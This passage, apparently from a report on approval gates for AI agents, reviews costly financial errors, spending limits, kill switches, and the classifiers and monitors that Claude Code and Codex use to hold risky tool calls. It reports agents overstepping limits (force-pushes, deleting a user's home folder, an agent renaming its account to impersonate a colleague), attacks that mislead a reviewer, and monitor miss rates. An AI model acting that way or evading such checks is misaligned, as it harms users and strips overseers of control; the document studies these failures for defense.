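A share trade binds both sides as soon as it executes. In the US it settles one business day later, and a supervisor could mistake that day for time to back out, but it is only for delivering the shares and the money.

Cryptocurrency payments have the fewest remedies because no bank or exchange controls the ledger. The companies that issue some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but for most other tokens the sender can only ask the recipient to return them.

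### An $81 trillion mistake that stayed in the bank

People and conventional software, not AI agents, made the errors in the next four cases. The cases are useful because regulators, courts and reporters have documented what happened after each error.

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The payments employee who handled the transaction and a second employee who checked it both missed the error, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and Citi reversed the credit several hours later. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports that no money left the bank.

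Citi said, in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Citigroup Accidentally Sends $81 Trillion To Client, Reverses Error Within Hours*, that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed". This is plausible, since $81 trillion is almost three times annual US GDP.

The size of the error probably made it easier to catch. If someone had typed $28,000 instead of $280, the bank's balances would have looked normal, and the customer might have spent the money before anyone noticed. A mistake that is large for the customer but small for the bank can be harder to catch than an impossibly large one.

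### Three people approved the Revlon payment

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, which repaid the loan in full three years early. The federal appeals court ruling *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022) describes how this happened.

To pay the interest, staff entered the loan in the bank's software as if Revlon were paying it off. They meant to send the principal, the amount Revlon had borrowed, to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. The software wired money out by default. To override this, staff had to set three fields, but the employee who entered the payment set only one.

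Citi required three people to review each payment of this kind. The colleague who checked the entry and the senior manager who approved it both wrongly believed that one field was enough. The manager wrote, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." The checker then saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES".

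He found the error the next morning in a routine comparison of the previous day's payments. Citi began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., some 20 hours after the transfers. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million.

The lenders had a strong reason to refuse. Investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Loans with a face value of $500 million would have sold for $100 million to $150 million, so the mistake had made them at least $350 million better off.

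New York law generally requires people to return a mistaken payment. But it makes an exception for some creditors who receive what they are owed without knowing of the mistake, and in 2021 a trial judge ruled that the lenders could keep the money. The Second Circuit overturned that decision on September 8, 2022, more than two years after the payment, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. The money was still available because the trial court had frozen it within days of Citi's lawsuits.

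### Does Revlon show that approval is useless?

Citi's mistaken Revlon payment is a serious objection to approval gates, because three people reviewed and approved it before it went out. Extra approvers help only if they don't all miss the same things. All three at Citi shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing.

But the case doesn't support intervening afterwards either. The morning review worked well and found the mistake soon after starting, but by then the money had been gone for about 15 hours. Only action before 6 p.m. the previous day could have kept the money in the bank.

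Approvers needed to see the amount and the destination in one statement, such as "$901.8 million will leave the bank." Showing the amount alone might not have been enough. That evening, the employee who had entered the payment sent his colleague screenshots with $894 million listed under "Amount Paid" and saw nothing wrong, because he thought the money had gone to the internal account.

A program could also have compared that total with the money coming in. Revlon had supplied only enough to cover the interest, and the outgoing payments were about 116 times as large. That check wouldn't have required anyone to understand the three fields.

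### Trades that could be stopped but not undone

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citi's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares as one basket. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, creating an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in which it fined the firm £27.8 million, traces what happened to the order.

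| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended while executing | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader received 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and could override most of them with one click without scrolling. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had earlier checked the basket's value in a field that showed minus 58,000,000, because a missing price feed had made the software use a price of −1. The trader had expected that number and seems to have stopped checking after seeing it.

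The system began selling at 8:56 a.m. The trader noticed a strange figure in a separate risk report at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. In those 14 minutes Citi sold $1.4 billion of shares, and one broad European index fell by just over 4%. Cancelling the order stopped the rest of the sale but didn't reverse the sales already made, and Citi lost $48 million.

The loss would have been far larger if the system had sold everything at once. It was splitting the orders into small pieces and spreading them over the day to get a good average price. This also gave the trader time to act, though it was not meant for catching errors.

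Knight Capital, an American trading firm, could not take back most of the trades it made by mistake on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which left an old program in place. That program had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was filled. Knight had since moved the counter elsewhere, so the program kept trading after orders were filled.

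Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). By the time it stopped, it had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. An attempted repair spread the fault to the seven healthy servers.

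Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, kept to its rules, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, defended the rules in a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), saying they gave the market certainty about which trades could be cancelled. The people on the other side of the trades had bought and sold in good faith, often at ordinary prices.

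Knight therefore had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake. Popper (2012) put the initial loss at $440 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

In all four cases, the outcome depended on where the money or shares had gone. Citi took longer to notice the $81 trillion credit than the share order, but it lost nothing on the credit because it controlled both accounts. In the Revlon case, recovery depended on how each lender chose to respond. In the two trading cases, acting quickly limited the firms' further losses but could not recover what had already traded.

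### An AI agent gives away its tokens

AI agents have begun to make similar mistakes. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger on X who had asked for a small sum for an uncle's medical treatment. Two days earlier, its creator, Nick Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. The token was separate from this money; strangers had created it in the agent's name, according to ForkLog.

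The agent wrote on X that it had meant to send four dollars and "accidentally sent him my entire holdings". Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that it sent about 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000. These accounts conflict, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250, not the four dollars the agent mentioned. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives a higher value. The price of such a token can change by the hour, and someone trying to sell 52 million of them at once might get much less than either valuation.

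The cause is uncertain too. Sikder blames a software bug. The Bitcoin Street Journal says a crash erased the agent's memory of its existing balance, so it mistook everything it owned for a recent small purchase. If that is right, the agent may have calculated correctly from the wrong balance. A program outside the agent could have read the balance from the wallet and held any transfer of more than, say, 5% of the balance.

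No operator could reverse the transfer, and the agent went on handing out smaller rewards. The wallet's owner bears the loss. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent's wallet can't be held responsible under existing US law. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), which retells this case, says the user is responsible for automated trading.

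### Why a limit on each payment isn't enough

A mistaken $4 tip in cryptocurrency is as irreversible as a $250,000 one. The size of an irreversible payment determines how much harm it does and whether the sender can survive the loss. Recipients are also more likely to return a small payment, since few people would go to court to keep $40.

The simplest safeguard is to limit the size of each payment and hold anything larger for a person to approve. This works against a single large error like Lobstar Wilde's, but not against many small ones. An agent with a $500 limit that wrongly pays 1,000 invoices can spend up to $500,000 without asking anyone.

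Citi's London desk blocked any single share order above $2 billion, but the mistaken basket contained 349 orders averaging about $1.3 billion each. In principle, 349 orders worth a total of $698 billion could have passed that limit. Citi's New York desk had also limited the value of the whole basket since 2013, and by the time of the error that limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that a similar limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

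Knight's trades were even smaller, at about 100 shares each. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so staff had to know it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost at once.

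A cumulative limit covers the total over a period. If B is the most an agent may spend in the period, C is what it has already spent and P is what it has committed but not yet paid, then the system should allow a new payment of x only if

C + P + x ≤ B

Suppose an agent may spend $10,000 a day. It has paid $7,000, and another $2,800 is pending. A new payment of $500 would bring the total to $10,300, so the system holds it. A system that ignored pending payments would count only $7,500 and allow the new payment. Knight's position limits had this flaw because they didn't count outstanding orders.

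A daily spending limit has to count spending by every agent that draws on the same money. If ten agents each have their own $10,000 limit, the company can lose $100,000 a day. The system must also reserve the money before it approves a payment, or two agents can check the balance at the same moment and both spend the last $500. A limit that resets at midnight lets an agent spend $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this.

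With a cumulative limit, a company also knows how much it can lose between reviews. If the limit is $10,000 a day and reviews are weekly, an agent can misspend up to $70,000 before the next review. If that is too much, the company can lower the limit or review more often.

US brokers must have both kinds of limit. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total. It also requires controls against orders that are the wrong price or size, individually or over a short period, or that look like duplicates. No such rule covers a company whose agents pay invoices, but duplicate payments are one of an agent's more likely errors. For example, if a supervisor restores an earlier checkpoint, the agent may repeat a payment it made after that checkpoint.

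Someone has to keep the limits up to date. Citi had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, Citi raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new setting until after the mistaken order two years later.

### Delays and kill switches

A company can give supervisors time to intervene by delaying payments before they become final. If it holds an agent's payments above $5,000 until 10 a.m. the next day, a supervisor can cancel one before then without the recipient's cooperation. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime, so the supervisor remains on the loop even though the payment would be irreversible once final.

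The delay helps only if someone checks the pending payments. Citi's morning check compared payments that had already gone out, so to catch the Revlon error during a delay, staff would have had to run the same comparison on pending payments. Delays can also cost money, because a supplier may charge for late payment and a trader who waits a day may get a much worse price.

When waiting is impractical, a company can release the money in parts. An agent issuing 1,000 refunds could send the first 20, then pause while a program compares their total with the approved claims. If the agent had misread cents as dollars, it would have overpaid 20 customers instead of 1,000.

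Trading firms rely more on kill switches, which cancel a program's outstanding orders and stop it from sending more. EU technical standards from 2017 require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The standards also require a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system disables it, and the strategy then stays off until a designated employee switches it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's program even if no one understood the fault.

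The EU standards also call for alerts within five seconds of a problem. Fast alerts do little good if nobody responds. Citi's system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds, but the desk covering for absent colleagues that morning didn't pass them on. Another team emailed a warning to that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citi a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024), partly for breaching the UK regulator's own rule on algorithmic trading.

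A kill switch also doesn't undo what the program has already done. Citi's trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares to offset a risk the firm had taken on for a client. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the firm had sold about 24 times that amount, leaving it with a large position it hadn't intended to take. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what happens after the stop, such as who may restart the program and who handles the positions it leaves.

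### Recording what the user agreed to

When an agent pays for something, the shop and the bank can't easily tell whether its user wanted the purchase. Technology and payment companies have begun to publish protocols for recording this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, uses "mandates", statements that the user signs cryptographically so that any changes to them can be detected.

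If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs a mandate for the exact items and price, which is an approval gate. If the user will be away, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as "buy two concert tickets, for no more than $200 in total, before Friday". The agent can then buy without asking again, and the shop can check that the purchase meets the conditions.

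The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the same month, can limit the payment credential. The agent's software gives the shop a token that only that shop can use, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Any attempt to charge more would fail, regardless of what the agent had told the shop.

These protocols are most useful when an agent does something its user didn't authorize. If the user signed a mandate for $200 and the agent spent $2,000, the signed record is good evidence in a dispute. It doesn't help when the agent follows its instructions but makes a poor choice, such as buying tickets for the right band in the wrong city. A signature also doesn't make a payment reversible, so under the same mandate, the user is much more likely to recover a card payment than a cryptocurrency payment.

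A signed mandate can also have the same weakness as a per-payment limit. "Spend no more than $200" might mean $200 for each purchase or $200 altogether, and an agent that runs every night could reach a per-purchase limit 30 times in a month. A user who wants to cap the loss at $200 has to sign a mandate that limits total spending.

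## How can a system decide which actions must wait?

A system can let safe kinds of tool call run immediately, always hold certain dangerous kinds, and have a program judge the rest. That program has to work out what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. Current systems that do this rarely interrupt people, but they still let some harmful actions through.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls

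Claude Code's auto mode runs each tool call through a fixed series of checks. Anthropic's current documentation describes roughly this order:

1. Rules written by the user or the company come first. They can allow a kind of call, forbid it, or require a person's approval.
2. Calls that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, run without further review.
3. A second model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
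4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Edits in the project folder can go ahead because version control lets someone review them later, but the classifier checks edits to a few protected files there, such as Git's records and Claude Code's settings. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let an agent skip the classifier.

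The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding.

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An agent therefore can't get an action approved by claiming that a file is its own, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

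More than twenty default rules tell the classifier what to block. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Disabling logging, installing login keys, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from unknown sources, searching for usable credentials |
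| Bypassing review or affecting other people | Changing live systems, altering jobs the agent didn't create |

The second group covers two kinds of action that need a decision beforehand: switching off logs and changing permissions. None of the four groups mentions payments, so a company whose agent pays invoices should add its own rule.

A clear instruction from the user can override most of these blocks. The built-in exception is sending sensitive data outside, which Anthropic classes as a "hard deny". To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denies.

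If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. This limit helps catch an agent that keeps trying new versions of a forbidden action.

### How often does auto mode get it wrong?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported tests on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

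| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary calls, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. A company protecting a production database might prefer to have a person review everything the first stage flags.

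The 17% figure represents only about nine missed actions in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

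Under the current rules, to approve a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers only one action. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can remove that message, so a written rule kept outside the conversation is safer.

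In its August 2026 comparison of flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Unequal flagging could also make a real advantage for auto mode look smaller than it is.

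People may also switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise manual approval's share of harm. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids both problems.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert invented attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for honest overreach.

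### A gate at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex mainly requires review for requests to leave the sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent can decide on them instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature, and Trębacz and colleagues report its results.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger for review | Most calls other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
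| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| Response to repeated blocks | Asks the person after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Synthetic cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The other rows show how the designs differ. Codex's reviewer has more evidence and can look up missing facts, but it also reads material that an attacker might have written. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

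In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests it received. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests could have interrupted the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many harmful requests the reviewer approved.

A sandbox gate works only when it is switched on, and it doesn't protect anything the agent can damage inside the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when the agent had full access, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to point a user's home folder setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to work in a sandbox and get approval before contacting unfamiliar websites.

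Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no gate, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review made a much larger difference, reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools.

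### Labeling tools in advance

Both companies' gates depend on a model's judgement, which can vary. A company can instead label each tool in advance and use the label to decide which calls to hold. Such a gate is quick and predictable, and an agent can't change its decision through persuasion.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this using their five classes, which run from "no effect" to "irreversible". Their gate lets actions in the two safest classes through and requires human approval for the other three. It treats unknown tools as irreversible unless a trusted description classifies them differently. Once an agent has read data, the gate also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

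The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests and counted the calls that each policy would have held. Some runs contained attacks, and they could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions held | Approvals needed in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Hold every write, allow every read | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
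| Classes plus the sequence rule | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The class-based gate caught 11 more attacks than the simple read/write rule and needed only nine more approvals. It caught those 11 only because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. An agent can leak data by putting it in the web address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, the gate caught only 18 attacks. The replay is therefore good evidence for watching web requests, but weak evidence that the five classes themselves are better than a simple rule.

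The gate would also have interrupted people often. It held about 22% of calls in the harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. The runs came from a single older model, and replaying them can't show whether a person would have refused the attacks.

### Looking for a way back before acting

A gate can also try to plan an undo before it lets an action run. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one for customer-service agents. A person first records which actions can reverse or compensate for which others. Before each change, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score φ from 0 to 1. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

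φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

An exact reversal scores close to 1. Compensation scores less, depending on what it loses, and an irreversible step scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose an undo sequence has two steps, one scoring 1 and the other 0.81 because of a small fee. The sequence scores 0.81, so the action runs. If the second step scored 0.75, POLAR would block it.

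The researchers tested POLAR with six models in three kinds of customer service, and average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores often fell, for one model from 0.455 to 0.213.

One likely reason is that POLAR blocked many returns and exchanges, which are hard to undo but are often what the customer wants. A gate based only on reversibility will block legitimate requests.

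It is also unclear whether planning an undo caused the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues tried a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline had none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet its gain of 0.087 was about the same as the full version's 0.080. Refusing to act may have produced most of the benefit. The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody checked how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

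### When harmless steps add up

Judging each action separately misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The message would have looked like an ordinary question to a coworker if a gate had checked it alone.

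The same study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the mistake occurred 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. A late action can therefore look reasonable because it follows logically from an earlier error. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds the effects of a whole task until a program has checked them together. In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage by reading a log that contains a secret key. It then summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is normal, but together they could post the key to everyone in the channel.

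Cordon saves file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the Slack message back to the secret key even if the agent has reworded the summary. When the task ends, Cordon checks all of it against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. It then releases the changes and messages, discards them, or asks a person to decide.

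The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Their versions of existing defenses stopped 14 of these actions, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but it would probably do less well elsewhere, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it tracks.

Approving every held task raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, with one approval per workflow. Rejecting them lowered the average to 23.6 seconds because the runs ended sooner. On harmless tasks from two public tests, the agent did about as well as before. Its score rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one test and stayed at 100% on the other.

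An outbox works well for messages that nobody needs until the task is finished. It works less well when the agent needs an answer partway through, such as a confirmed flight time before it books a taxi. Cordon also can't hold effects it doesn't detect, such as those of an unsupported plugin.

### What does the approver need to know?

When a gate does ask a person, the request should describe the effect of the action as well as the command. For the Slack message, a useful request might read:

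> The agent is about to send 40 people in the on-call channel a summary based on a log that contains a secret key. You asked it to notify the team but didn't mention sharing the log. Nobody can fully take back the message after people read it.

This shows the approver where the data came from, who will receive it, what the user asked for and whether anyone can undo the action. The command alone would contain little more than a channel name and some text. Facts about the current state also help. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result.

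An approval should also have narrow limits. Chen and colleagues tie each approval to a single action, destination and period of time. If a manager approves deleting a folder at 9:00, a colleague may have added files to it by 3:00, so the approval should no longer apply. In Codex, a user can override a refusal for only one retry of the exact action. The reviewer considers the override but can still refuse.

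### What if nobody answers?

A gate needs a rule for what to do when the approver is asleep or in a meeting. If it waits indefinitely, the agent may lose a night's work. If it lets the action run after a delay, it treats silence as consent. The safest general rule is to deny the action but let the agent continue with other work.

When an agent in auto mode tries to delete an important folder, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code asks the user first. According to Anthropic, the request in the terminal shows a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues. After three unanswered requests, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. It also denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict.

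The right response to repeated blocks is less obvious when no person is present. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. It now refuses the action and lets the run continue. This saves useful work but also gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

An agent also needs the reason an action didn't run. When the reviewer times out, Codex reports this to the agent and includes a note that a timeout doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Otherwise the agent might abandon a good plan.

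Denying an urgent action can itself do harm. If a website's security certificate expires at midnight, denying the renewal could take the site offline. A company should identify such actions in advance and have a second approver on call.

### Sorting eight actions

Suppose the office manager must decide which of the tidying agent's actions should wait. The agent can also send email, change some settings and pay small invoices, and it may spend up to $500 a day. The manager reviews its work every Friday. The drive's trash keeps files for 30 days, and there is no other backup.

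| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Time before harm is permanent | Reach | Effect on oversight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | Yes | No fixed limit | One file | None | Run |
| Move 30 duplicates to the trash | Yes | 30 days | 30 files | None | Run |
| Empty the trash | No | None | Every deleted file | Removes the means of repair | Hold |
| Email five colleagues a meeting time | A correction is enough | Until the meeting | Five colleagues | None | Run |
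| Email a contract to a client | No | Seconds | Outside the company | None | Hold |
| Pay a $40 invoice by instant transfer | Only if the recipient agrees | Seconds | $40 | None | Run within the daily limit |
| Make an account a drive administrator | Not what someone does with it | Seconds | The whole drive | Can change who supervises | Hold for two people |
| Cut log storage from 365 days to 7 | Only until tonight's clean-up | Hours | 358 days of records | Removes evidence | Hold for two people |

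The manager should first consider how an action would affect oversight. An action that would weaken the record, the permissions or the means of repair should wait, even if it looks reversible. The cut in log storage, for example, looks reversible but should wait because it would weaken the record.

For the other actions, the manager can check whether each could still be undone at the next review. Files in the trash will still be there on Friday, so those deletions can run. The $40 payment is much harder to reverse, but the daily limit keeps the possible loss small. No such limit applies to the contract, and one email could reveal confidential terms.

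Whether an action must wait sometimes depends on quantity. Moving 30 files to the trash is routine, but moving all 4,000 could stop the office from working until someone restores them. As with payments, the gate should count the running total. A limit of 100 files a day would let the ordinary clean-up continue and hold anything larger.

Which actions must wait also depends on the Friday review. If the manager goes away for five weeks, moving files to the trash should wait too, until someone else takes over the review.

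## What do laws and official guidance require?

Neither EU nor UK law requires a person to approve everything an AI agent does. Binding law mostly covers particular uses, such as hiring or recognizing faces, and has little to do with deleted databases or mistaken payments. Official guidance addresses these problems more directly by recommending approval before an agent takes an irreversible action or deletes logs, but it is mostly voluntary. A few fields have binding rules, such as the limits US brokers must place on orders.

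### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as some that form part of regulated products. A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of how freely it acts. The high-risk requirements therefore apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that tidies a shared drive, even if it can delete every file.

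Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
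- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

A working stop button is not enough to meet the last requirement. Knight Capital could disconnect its trading program, but that still left it holding billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. The requirement about over-reliance is weaker, since it covers only awareness. In the sabotage study, many developers accepted malicious code even after a monitor had warned them about it.

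*Recital 73* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in limits that the system can't override. An agent that can edit its own approval settings would fall short of this. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example from camera footage). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a camera system identifies a visitor as someone banned from a stadium, security staff can't turn the visitor away when only one guard has confirmed the match. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match does the most harm.

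None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems in the listed fields and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

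### Can supervision without prior approval satisfy Article 14?

On-the-loop supervision can probably satisfy the article for actions that a supervisor can still put right, but probably not for serious actions that nobody can put right. Courts haven't had to settle the question, because the article doesn't apply yet.

Much of the wording favors on-the-loop supervision, because it describes people monitoring a system, stopping it or reversing what it has done after it has started acting. Oversight also has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which allows lighter supervision where little can go wrong. The special rule for biometric matches also suggests that not every high-risk system needs prior approval, since lawmakers would have had less reason to write the rule if they all did. This is not conclusive, because the rule also adds a second person and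 may exist for that reason.

The opposing argument starts from the article's aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supervisor who learns of harm only after it occurs hasn't prevented it. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and they can't do that if every output takes effect immediately. An online guide, agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, similarly argues that oversight includes being able to intervene before harm occurs.

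Suppose a public agency uses an agent to review welfare payments, and an official checks its work every Friday. The official can end a wrongly extended payment and perhaps recover the money. But if the agent wrongly suspends a payment on Monday, a family may go four days without money for food before the official restores it. The agency could reasonably defend checking extensions after they take effect, but it would be much harder to defend doing the same with suspensions.

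### Does a later correction count as human involvement?

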